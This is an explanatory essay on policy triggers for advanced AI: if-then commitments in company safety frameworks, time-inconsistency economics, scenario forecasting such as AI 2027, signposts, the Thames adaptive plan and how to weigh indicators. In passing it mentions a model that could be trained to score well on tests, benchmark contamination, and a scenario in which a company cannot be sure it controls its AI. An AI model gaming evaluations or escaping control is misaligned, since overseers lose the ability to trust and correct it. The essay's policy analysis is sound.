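# Using AI Scenarios to Set Policy Triggers in Advance

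## Policy triggers and the case for committing in advance

A policy trigger is an observable condition, agreed in advance, that starts an agreed response. American banking law uses such triggers. Until 1991, supervisors had almost complete discretion over when to close a failing bank. Since then, federal law has required them to take specified steps once a bank's capital (the owners' stake) falls below set thresholds (Buol and Vaughan, *Rules vs. Discretion*, 2003).

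Since 2023, AI companies, researchers and governments have tried to write triggers of this kind for advanced AI. These usually take the form of if-then commitments, which are promises that if an AI model has a specified capability, specified safeguards will be in place, with a delay if they are not. Most of these promises are in companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards.

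### One trigger, taken apart

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky works through a single example at length. He helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage.

In his example, the tripwire capability (the "if" of the commitment) is a model's ability to stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, answering questions and looking at photographs of work in progress. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and fewer still of those would want to. A model that could replace the expert would give that knowledge to anyone with access to it.

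The indicator is the result of capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Ideally, an evaluator would recruit determined people with no relevant training, give them basic equipment and the model, and see whether they produced a weapon more often than a control group with only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes more practical substitutes. Participants might attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen. A human expert might play a future model over chat, and evaluators would then use the transcripts to write questions for quick automated tests. The simplest substitute is a set of biology and chemistry questions, which was the most common method when he wrote. These questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a low score is reassuring, but a high score shows little about whether the model could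 help someone produce a weapon.

In his notes, Karnofsky sets the threshold at a better than 10 per cent chance of success for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He does not specify how much damage would count as catastrophic. The practical tests also do not give a probability of success, so someone has to judge from a score on a question set how likely a novice would be to succeed in a laboratory.

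In the frameworks Karnofsky surveys, that someone is the developer. Two of the companies said they would involve their boards or staff in key decisions, and they intended to commission outside audits. Karnofsky thinks the approach will depend in the long run on qualified external auditors and on regulation.

Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model). A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, which is why some frameworks set their triggers below the level of real danger. Karnofsky regards all of this as prototyping and expects that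 many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two.

The same example helps define some terms. A scenario is a detailed, step-by-step account of one way the future could go, though it need not be the most likely way. For example, a company might release a strong biology model in March, and an untrained group might have a working protocol by the autumn. A forecast attaches a probability or range to a claim about the future, such as a 20 per cent chance that some model will meet Karnofsky's threshold by the end of next year. An indicator is something observable that people track to help tell which scenario is unfolding. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which something is supposed to happen. It becomes a trigger only when a response is attached to it, and people can agree on a trigger even if they disagree about the forecast.

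Triggers also differ in how much they leave to be decided after they fire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, compares a dozen company frameworks. Under Meta's, the company stops development if a model is rated "critical". Under NVIDIA's, the highest risk score requires a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, and Microsoft's upper levels require further review and mitigations. NVIDIA could therefore review and approve a high-scoring model without breaking its commitment, while Meta, at least on paper, could not do the same with a critical one. But Meta's response begins only when someone at Meta rates the model critical. Fixing the response in advance moves the discretion to the person who declares the threshold crossed, and that person has more to lose by declaring it when the response is more burdensome.

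### Why agree early

One reason to commit in advance is that laws take a long time to pass. The newsletter Transformer considers a case in which legislators wait until a model has crossed a tripwire and then take another 24 months to act. Whether that is too late depends on the lead time, which is the gap between a trigger firing and the harm it is meant to prevent. If the harm follows within six months, a law that takes two years to pass can't prevent it.

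*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligent assistance might not speed this up much. It gives a small example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Although nearly everyone involved wanted speed, the key American regulatory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

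*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposes policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, with strict requirements if progress is fast and looser ones if it slows. Legislators would debate the rules in advance, while there is time, and the only task left for later would be to measure whether AI had reached a milestone.

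Parties can also agree more easily before they know which of them will lose out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the hypothetical example of a bargain between the United States and China. Before the outcome is known, each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources that follow superintelligence to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them. The expected share is the same, but the guarantee removes the risk of getting nothing. Once one country has won everything, it has no reason to sign.

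Company triggers rely on a milder kind of ignorance. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, set out the idea for AI developers. It was meant to appeal both to people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and to people who think it is too early to worry. Karnofsky explains that both might agree because the worried expect important safeguards soon, while the sceptical expect to have to do little beyond some testing. This makes a coalition possible, but it is fragile because the sceptics' support rests on their forecast that the trigger won't be met. If it is met, they will have agreed to something much more demanding than they expected, and they will have strong reason to reopen the terms.

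### Time inconsistency

People can reopen the terms in good faith. A plan that was the best option when they made it may no longer be the best when the time comes to carry it out, even if events have gone as they expected. Economists call this time inconsistency.

For a long time, economists saw little need to bind policymakers to rules. As Stanley Fischer recounted in 1988, discretion had seemed better than rules because a central bank that was free to choose could adopt a good policy without a rule requiring it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed where this reasoning fails. Suppose it is best that nobody builds houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them. The government announces that it will build no dams or levees. People expect it to want to protect them once they have moved in, so they build houses, and army engineers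 then build the levees. The government ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, even though each of its decisions was sensible at the time.

The two-period version of their argument is short. Social welfare S depends on the public's decisions x₁ and x₂ and on the government's policies π₁ and π₂. A government that chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives treats x₁ as settled, and so it picks the π₂ for which

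(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government choosing in advance would also count the effect of the expected π₂ on what people do in the first period:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The two conditions are the same only if the added term is zero. That happens when expectations about later policy do not change earlier behaviour, or when that change does not affect welfare.

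An AI developer approaching a danger point can be in the same position. Suppose that a rival must decide, a year beforehand, whether to spend its money on safeguards or on getting there faster, and that its choice depends on whether it expects the developer to stop. The developer's payoffs, in invented units, might look like this:

| What the rival expected and did | Developer stops at the danger point | Developer continues |
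|---|---|---|
| Expected a stop, invested in safeguards | 6 | 8 |
| Expected no stop, raced | 1 | 3 |

Beforehand, the developer prefers to stop, because it gets 6 if the rival believes it will stop and only 3, in the lower row, if the rival expects it to continue. When the time comes, the rival has already spent its money, and continuing gives the developer 2 more in either row. A rival that can work this out will not believe a bare promise, so the developer gets 3 instead of 6. The promise becomes believable if breaking it would reduce the developer's payoff by more than 2, through a fine or lost trust.

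The lower row also shows how commitment can go wrong. A developer that binds itself while its rival races regardless gets 1, the worst figure in the table. In the notation above, ∂x₁/∂π₂ is zero, so the promise has no effect on the rival. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic gave a similar reason for revising its own policy in 2026. To limit this risk, both early proposals allow for an escape clause, a condition set in advance under which a commitment lapses or may be suspended. Karnofsky's sample wording releases a company if some actor outside the commitments is close to building more capable models. METR would also ask a company that used the clause to exhaust the alternatives first, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling is no longer safe.

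The analogy with economic policy is imperfect. Kydland and Prescott assumed a government that shares the public's aims, and showed that its plan fails even so. A developer's payoffs may leave out most of the harm to others. Its temptation to continue is probably stronger than any in their model, and a penalty large enough to make the developer's promise believable may still be too small to protect the public.

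### The case for discretion

Sometimes the later judgement is better than the one made when the threshold was written. A developer that reaches its threshold and carries on may be giving in to the extra 2 units, or it may have learned that the danger is smaller than it first looked. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which, and a strict rule forbids carrying on in either case.

Buol and Vaughan use a flood-plain example to show the drawback of a strict rule. If a river that hardly ever floods destroys the homes of people who took no foolish risk, a rule of "no bailout, period" leaves them with nothing. They argue that discretion is most valuable when the environment is uncertain, and least harmful when policymakers are insulated from political pressure or have a reputation for keeping their word. AI is about as uncertain as any field could be. The second condition is much more doubtful for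 companies that compete commercially, since they have the most to gain from interpreting their own thresholds generously.

Early rules for AI have become outdated quickly. Anthropic (2026) reported that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote about the company's revision, saying that he had always thought of the original as a first version and was frustrated that people read it as "binding oneself to the mast". A reader replied on the forum LessWrong that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. A first attempt at regulating an unfamiliar risk should be open to correction, but if the party bound by a rule can change it alone, just when complying becomes a burden, rivals and governments have little reason to plan around the promise.

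Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious, and institutions that make the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress might legislate economic rules that take effect only after two years. That delay would be far too long for AI, because several generations of models would be released in the meantime. The principle behind it, that nobody should be able to rewrite a rule to suit the decision in front of them, applies better to AI.

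A rule can also respond to circumstances. Buol and Vaughan contrast a flat ban on flood relief with a rule that pays every victim up to 10 per cent of the value of the damaged property. A trigger is a rule of the second sort. It works well under uncertainty that its writers foresaw, such as when a capability will arrive, but badly if they chose the wrong capability or the wrong test. Partly for this reason, Transformer favours a law that requires companies to adopt if-then commitments and keep to them, but does not yet prescribe what those commitments should be. The drawback is that companies would still write the rules that bind them.

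### How if-then commitments spread

Anthropic published the first company policy on 19 September 2023, according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. METR published a general account a week later, asking that any such policy cover five things: the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, the procedures for catching early signs of them, the response if protections fall behind, and the means for outsiders to check that the company was keeping its promises. A month later, after feedback from readers, METR edited the page to make clear that it did not intend these policies as a substitute for regulation.

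OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues called in *Science* for major AI companies to lay out detailed if-then commitments, open to independent scrutiny, to bridge the time until regulations were complete. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 developers from several countries signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks. That September, Karnofsky's paper gave a rough timetable: a year or two of voluntary experiment, then industry standards and third-party audits, and regulation based on tested commitments perhaps two years away.

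According to Anthropic, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all already call for developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. The commitments have also begun to affect what companies do. In 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because early warning tests had raised an alert or because they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. Rivals copied the first frameworks, which is some evidence that companies respond to one another's promises, although publishing a framework is far easier than stopping at a danger point. But as of early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, few outsiders had assessed whether developers were complying with their own frameworks, and no standardised external audit existed.

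## From a detailed AI scenario to observable signs

For Karnofsky's bioweapons trigger, it is fairly clear what to test for, because the harm would follow closely from the capability. Other risks arise only after a longer chain of events, in which a company automates its own research, a rival catches up, a government takes sides, and at some point the outcome becomes very hard to change. Setting a trigger for such a risk requires working out which early events distinguish the bad course from the harmless ones, and detailed scenarios are one place to look for those events.

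### What AI scenarios supply

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research and builds superhuman AI in less than three years. They wrote it one period at a time, then scrapped the result and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play the companies and governments) and on comments from more than 100 people. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", depending on what OpenBrain does with an AI system that it can't be sure it controls. The stated goal is predictive accuracy, and the text makes many dated claims that anyone can check. The team considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work), but their median estimates were later, so they never thought that the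 story would probably come true on schedule.

In July 2026 several of the same people published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a recommendation in the form of a story. In it, the United States and China act in time to prevent a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project, the group behind both scenarios, recommends adopting this "Plan A" and predicts the effects that would follow. Besides the signs of approaching danger that a forecast such as *AI 2027* provides, it is worth tracking the conditions that must hold for a recommended plan to work. One reader of the launch announcement pointed out that, by 2028, political leaders would have to believe that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from competition with China. The reader thought this far from assured.

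The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, published in July 2025, has five scenarios built around two variables: whether automated research drives rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings and a list of assumptions. In "Plateau", for example, progress has stalled by the end of 2026, and the leading company stakes everything on one last enormous training run. If the run brings only modest gains, AI stocks crash and the technology becomes a cheap, useful tool. If it produces reliable agents, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and by December 2027 outsiders have removed its safeguards.

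The method the Centre for Future Generations used to build these scenarios is at least as useful for setting triggers as the stories themselves. Its team started with 25 factors that could change major policy or investment decisions, kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another, and gave each a yes-or-no definition, which allows 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. The definitions can be used directly as candidate indicators, although some would be much easier to observe than others. The table lists five of the original 25 factors, and its last column gives a judgement about who could observe each one.

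| Factor | The Centre's definition | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them to do so | Mainly the developers |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors | Only someone with access to unreleased models |
| Powerful open-weight models | The weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations are public | Anyone, if the developer discloses the training run |
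| Job loss | AI raises US unemployment by at least 5 percentage points over the baseline | Statistical agencies, after the event and with arguments about the cause |
| Scalable alignment | A known method reliably gives AI systems their developer's goals, even where people can no longer judge the results | Perhaps nobody |

The Centre left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are public and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse more relevant to policy, not because it considered these futures unlikely. This is reasonable for a planning exercise, but anyone who used the scenarios to estimate how often open-weight models lead to disaster would get far too high a figure. The Centre also set aside, as a factor, the possibility that a leading company crosses a threshold in its own safety framework without the required safeguards. It was unsure whether the company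 would really pause or find a way to carry on.

### How AI 2027 has scored

Dated predictions let people check a scenario as events unfold. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a "pace of progress" multiplier, in which 1 means a quantity is moving as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. By early 2026 the overall multiplier was about 0.65, and most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

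Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The leading American companies were within about two months of one another, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. An official who had chosen the benchmark as a sign would have concluded that AI was well behind the scenario, while one who had chosen revenue would have concluded that it was slightly ahead.

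The overall figure also depends on how the scores are averaged. The scorers averaged by category and got 65 per cent. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, largely because seven of the fifteen concern computing power. One of the lowest scores was for uplift, here the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the scorers said the low score came mostly from a change of mind about the level of uplift, rather than about how fast it was growing.

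In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Some of that improvement may be an artefact of dropping older predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that had turned out too high, as the AI Futures Project notes in the fuller version of the update. In the scenario's "China Wakes Up" section, China's government has consolidated the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026. The authors report that this does not seem to have happened. But they had predicted a gap of about six months between the best Chinese and American models, which is close to the seven months they now estimate.

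The authors are scoring their own predictions, though they publish both the predictions and the calculations. A more serious limitation for anyone designing triggers is that every prediction scored so far comes from the early part of the scenario, where capability, spending and use all rise. Many less alarming scenarios begin the same way, so a good score on these predictions is some evidence about the speed of progress but hardly any about which ending is more likely.

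The August update's three forecasters still disagree widely about timing. They forecast when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code, assuming that only technical limits slow progress. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent chance of this happening by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Only months earlier, Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029, before the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. Policymakers would have to choose one of these forecasts to set a fixed start date for a policy, but not to set a trigger.

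### Scenario scrutiny

Scenarios can also expose weaknesses in a proposed response. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal improves the world. At each step, the writer has to say what happens next and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests. If the writer can't produce a plausible story, something is wrong with the proposal.

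When drafting their scenario, the authors wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had built an AI that outperforms human programmers. When they wrote this down, they saw that a robust agreement would be much more difficult without technology to verify each side's compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. So they added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. The exercise also changed their view of what governments should be doing now.

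The same test works on triggers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the research organisation RAND whose first draft came mostly from language models under human direction. It suggests that planners should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Suppose a legislature went further and required a pause at that point. In March, a developer's internal figure stands at 48 per cent. Nobody outside the company knows this, its main rival is a month or two behind, and the company can redraw its list of what counts as a research task. In the obvious continuation, the figure never reaches 50. For the trigger to fire, the scenario needs a common definition of a research task and an outsider with the right to check the figures, both in place well before March.

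The AI Futures Project admits that the method has drawbacks. Readers of a story can't tell which details its author is sure of and which are guesses, so debates can get stuck on trivial points. Writing the story can also create false confidence, because the author becomes more certain while skipping over parts that are still confused. The project thinks the biggest risk is anchoring, or giving too much weight to one scenario. People tend to rate an event as more likely if they can easily imagine it, and spending months describing a future makes it much easier to imagine. An official who has anchored on one scenario will watch for its signs and may miss those of another. The project recommends writing several scenarios and favouring policies that would work in many of them.

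One reader objected that the question about interests assumes governments are rational, and that recent American policy on tariffs and export controls does not seem to pursue any stable interest. The paper partly allows for this, since it requires only that a writer explain why an actor fails to follow its incentives. Still, a policy that survives scrutiny has met only a minimum requirement. The paper compares it to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand from every bidder but which is not enough to win the contract.

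### From a decision to a sign

Starting from a decision that somebody will have to make works better than listing everything observable in a scenario, which produces far more signs than anyone could follow. The planner finds the points where the future could branch in ways that would change that decision, and lists the assumptions behind each branch. The planner then chooses signs that appear early and are much more likely on one branch than on the others.

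Most of this approach comes from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method developed at RAND for the US Army as the Cold War ended and plans that extrapolated from current trends became unreliable. Planners take an existing plan and look for the assumptions whose failure would force major changes to it. They then ask which of these could fail within the planning period, and for each one define "signposts", which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that the assumption is becoming safer or less safe.

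Their best illustration is about the oil company Shell and comes from a book by Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high, which depended partly on an informal agreement among European countries to buy no more than 35 per cent of their oil and gas from the Soviet Union. If relations with Moscow improved, those countries might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas would push prices down. Shell's planners therefore wrote a scenario, the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy and opened up to the West. They asked who might lead such a change, and their answers included Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist named Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

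That appointment would have meant nothing to most people in the West. It was informative to Shell because it fitted the reform scenario well and would have been surprising in most of the other scenarios. The account doesn't detail what Shell did about the platform, so it is better evidence that planners can find such signs than that the signs improve decisions.

Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and hard to fake, and they found the first requirement harder to meet. In one of their imagined futures, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Neither a single UN intervention nor interventions in three of the next four conflicts would establish that this was happening. Despite a concerted effort, their workshop found no single incident that would clearly show it. Technological change was easier to detect. If foreign countries were learning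 to defeat American long-range weapons, they would demonstrate the technology first, and the usual delay between a demonstration and a working system would give an approximate schedule. Even so, anti-tank weapons took armies by surprise in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

Some assumptions can fail without warning, so the method also includes hedging actions, which prepare for a failure before there is any sign of it. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, Dewar uses a dinner date to show how hedges differ from signposts. If you plan to eat on the patio, the weather forecast is a signpost. Your car may break down without warning, so asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow a car on Friday is a hedge. Some AI risks are like the breakdown. If progress inside a company could accelerate within weeks, the first visible sign may come too late for any response that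 takes months to organise, and governments would have to prepare that response without waiting for a trigger.

There is little hard evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove the value of a planning method, and they judge it by whether planners find it useful. The book also describes a few cases, including a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 depended on the economy continuing to boom. Its planners had already started to think about a downturn when the market fell, so they were less surprised than they would otherwise have been, though not fully prepared.

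### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) extended this approach to sequences of decisions. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a planner sets out a long-term vision, commits only to actions needed soon, and sets up a framework for choosing later ones. Each policy has a limited and uncertain life. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, call the conditions under which a policy stops meeting its objectives an "adaptation tipping point". Planners often draw the possible sequences as a metro map, with time or changing conditions along one axis, to show where each policy stops working and which alternatives remain. They also define signals for when to switch policies or reconsider the sequence.

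The flood plan for London and the Thames Estuary, Thames Estuary 2100, is a working example. The Environment Agency, the public body responsible, and its partners first published the plan in 2012, and it has since been fully revised. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency checks a fixed set of indicators every five years, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of homes at risk, and updates the plan every ten.

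The most important physical limit is how often the Thames Barrier can close. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the barrier will have to close for more daily high tides as the sea rises, and that if it closes too often, engineers can't maintain it properly and it becomes less reliable. Raising the defences upstream delays this problem because the agency can then let higher tides through. Eventually London will need another solution, and the seven options include upgrading the barrier and building a new one.

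The first ten-year review found that the rise in sea level had accelerated. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives the average as 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 mm a year over the whole period from 1911 to 2018. The agency then changed its dates. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the main ones:

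| Step | Original deadline | Revised deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |

The option the agency chooses must be working by 2070. The agency moved the decision to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction begins. Two of the options looked best in 2012, but by 2023 their advantage in cost and benefit had narrowed so much that the agency decided to keep all the options open.

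The agency had fixed in advance what it would measure and when it would have to review the results, but nobody was required to start building when the sea reached a given level. The agency used its own judgement to turn the indicators into new deadlines. Deadlines in public works often slip, but the agency moved these earlier.

The conditions were favourable, however. Sea level does not respond to lobbying and, unlike an AI model, cannot be trained to score well on a test. The agency also does not lose business to a rival by reporting a bad result. A five-year review suits an indicator that moves by a few millimetres a year, but Sarma and colleagues think that even annual assessments would be too slow for AI if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made a set of forecasts for the year in mid-January, and by early March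 its forecast for the length of software task that AI can complete was already clearly too low.

### How much a sign is worth

Suppose a government tests new AI models before their public release and has to decide whether to also test models that developers use only internally. Its current policy depends on the assumption that released models are close to the best that exist. In one branch of the scenario, AI speeds up AI research so much that a developer's internal models pull far ahead of anything outsiders have seen. Sarma and colleagues describe this as rapid progress in capability with slow diffusion into the economy. In the other branch, progress continues at about its current rate and internal models stay a month or two ahead.

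A candidate sign is that audited records at two leading developers show research projects taking half as long as a year earlier, with the same computing budget. All the probabilities that follow are invented for illustration. Say that the government gives the dangerous branch a 10 per cent chance, that the sign would appear 90 per cent of the time on that branch, and that it would appear 20 per cent of the time otherwise, perhaps because the companies had reorganised or taken on easier projects. If the sign appears, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the dangerous branch:

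P(danger | sign) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3.

Suppose the danger is real in 100 of 1,000 possible futures. The sign appears in 90 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900. It therefore appears in 270 futures, and the danger is real in only a third of them. Although the sign almost always accompanies the danger, most of its appearances are false alarms because the danger was unlikely to begin with.

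The likelihood ratio measures a sign's strength. It is the probability of seeing the sign on the dangerous branch divided by the probability of seeing it otherwise. Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 4.5 gives odds of 1 to 2, which is the same one-third probability. The next table compares this sign with two others.

| Sign | Chance on the dangerous branch | Chance otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger if it appears | If it does not |
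|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects take half as long | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 33% | 1.4% |
| AI proves a famous theorem | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| A developer withholds its best model for six months while its researchers rely on it | 30% | 2% | 15 | 62.5% | 7.4% |

The theorem would make headlines, but it would appear on nearly every path, dangerous or not, so seeing it would move the estimate by only half a percentage point. A trigger tied to it would fire almost regardless of whether the danger was real. Vivid events like this come easily to mind when people read a scenario, and they improve the story, so a planner who picks the most striking moments will tend to collect signs with ratios close to 1.

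The withheld model is the opposite kind of sign. It usually would not appear even if the danger were real, so its absence is only weak evidence of safety. If it did appear, it would be strong evidence of danger, because it has few harmless explanations. Shell's economist was a sign of this type. A government would want some signs that rarely miss the danger and others that rarely raise a false alarm, because one indicator is unlikely to do both.

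Two signs with a ratio of 4.5 would together raise the probability from 10 to 69 per cent if they were independent on each branch. Signs in AI often won't be independent. For example, two coding benchmarks may rise together because one training method improved both, in which case the second adds little evidence.

The 20 per cent false-alarm rate is the hardest number to estimate. A scenario such as *AI 2027* describes a dangerous path in detail, but estimating the false-alarm rate requires equally careful scenarios in which the same sign appears and nothing terrible follows. Few people write those, and the Centre for Future Generations deliberately left some out. If the true rate were 40 per cent, the sign would raise the probability of danger only to 20 per cent. Sarma and colleagues give a reason to fear that the estimate is too low. A rising share of automated research may be needed just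 to keep progress at its present pace, in which case it would appear on the harmless branch as well. The sign in this example measures how long projects take, rather than how much of the work AI does, partly to reduce that problem.

Whether a one-in-three chance is enough to act on depends on the drawbacks of the response and what it would prevent. That chance might justify extending the tests to internal models but not halting development.

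### Security, labour and investment

The signs that are useful also depend on the policy. AI could gain a capability, spread through the economy and transform society at quite different times, and Sarma and colleagues match each policy area to the stage that matters for it.

For security, governments would act on demonstrated capability. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it, so governments need to test models before release and should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Capability alone is not quite enough, though, because whether a model that finds software flaws helps attackers more than defenders depends on conditions outside the laboratory.

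Policies on jobs can wait until effects show up in employment, wages and productivity. Benchmark scores are a poor guide here, because a model may be capable of a job for years before employers reorganise around it. Sarma and colleagues add the condition that governments prepare their responses in advance. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so without that preparation they would not be ready when a labour trigger was met. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, displacement could be too sudden for a response that starts only once it is visible.

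They recommend no trigger for investment in research, skills and computing infrastructure. These projects take years to produce results, and stopping and starting them whenever the forecasts change would waste much of the money.

The report nevertheless argues against automatic "trip wires". It notes that AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. It concludes that indicators are useful for structuring regular assessment and giving people a shared vocabulary, but that governments should not commit to specific responses in advance. The history is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because no government had attached a response to those milestones. The report's other reasons are stronger: people find it difficult to specify capability thresholds in advance, they disagree about what a result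 means, and the right response depends on unforeseen circumstances. These are good grounds for making the first response modest. The Thames plan suggests one option, which is to agree that a sign will lead to a review with a deadline.

### Indicators wear out

A benchmark can stop being informative within a couple of years. MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the leading model scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent. Since then many of the best models have clustered in the high 80s, too close together for the test to separate them. Sarma and colleagues recount that some of the improvement may have come from models having already seen the questions. When researchers removed one of the multiple-choice answers, GPT-4 supplied the missing text 57 per cent of the time. A model may therefore cross a threshold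 set on a public benchmark for reasons that have little to do with the danger, and after that the benchmark can't measure further progress.

The report recommends tests with new questions every month, private question sets under strict access controls, and several imperfect indicators rather than one definitive measure. The people who write a trigger could also agree from the start on how to replace an indicator. Otherwise they will have to argue about it when each possible replacement would give a different result.

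In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues changed the measures they use for forecasting. They had relied on METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. They now see two large problems with it. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards, and small differences there produce very different dates. So they added coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies) and the leading developer's annualised revenue alongside it. They also use the revised model to estimate the effect of pacing proposals, some of which they wrote themselves.

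Revenue is easy to measure and difficult to fake for long. It is also a step removed from capability, because it depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Uplift is closer to what the authors want to know, and they give it the most weight. In their simplest model, the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate. If u₀ is uplift today, d the doubling time in months and u* the uplift at which coding is fully automated, the number of months remaining is

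t = d × log₂[(u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. At that rate, reaching the target takes 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which is May 2028 when counted from August 2026.

All three measures gave similar dates, which the authors found encouraging. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

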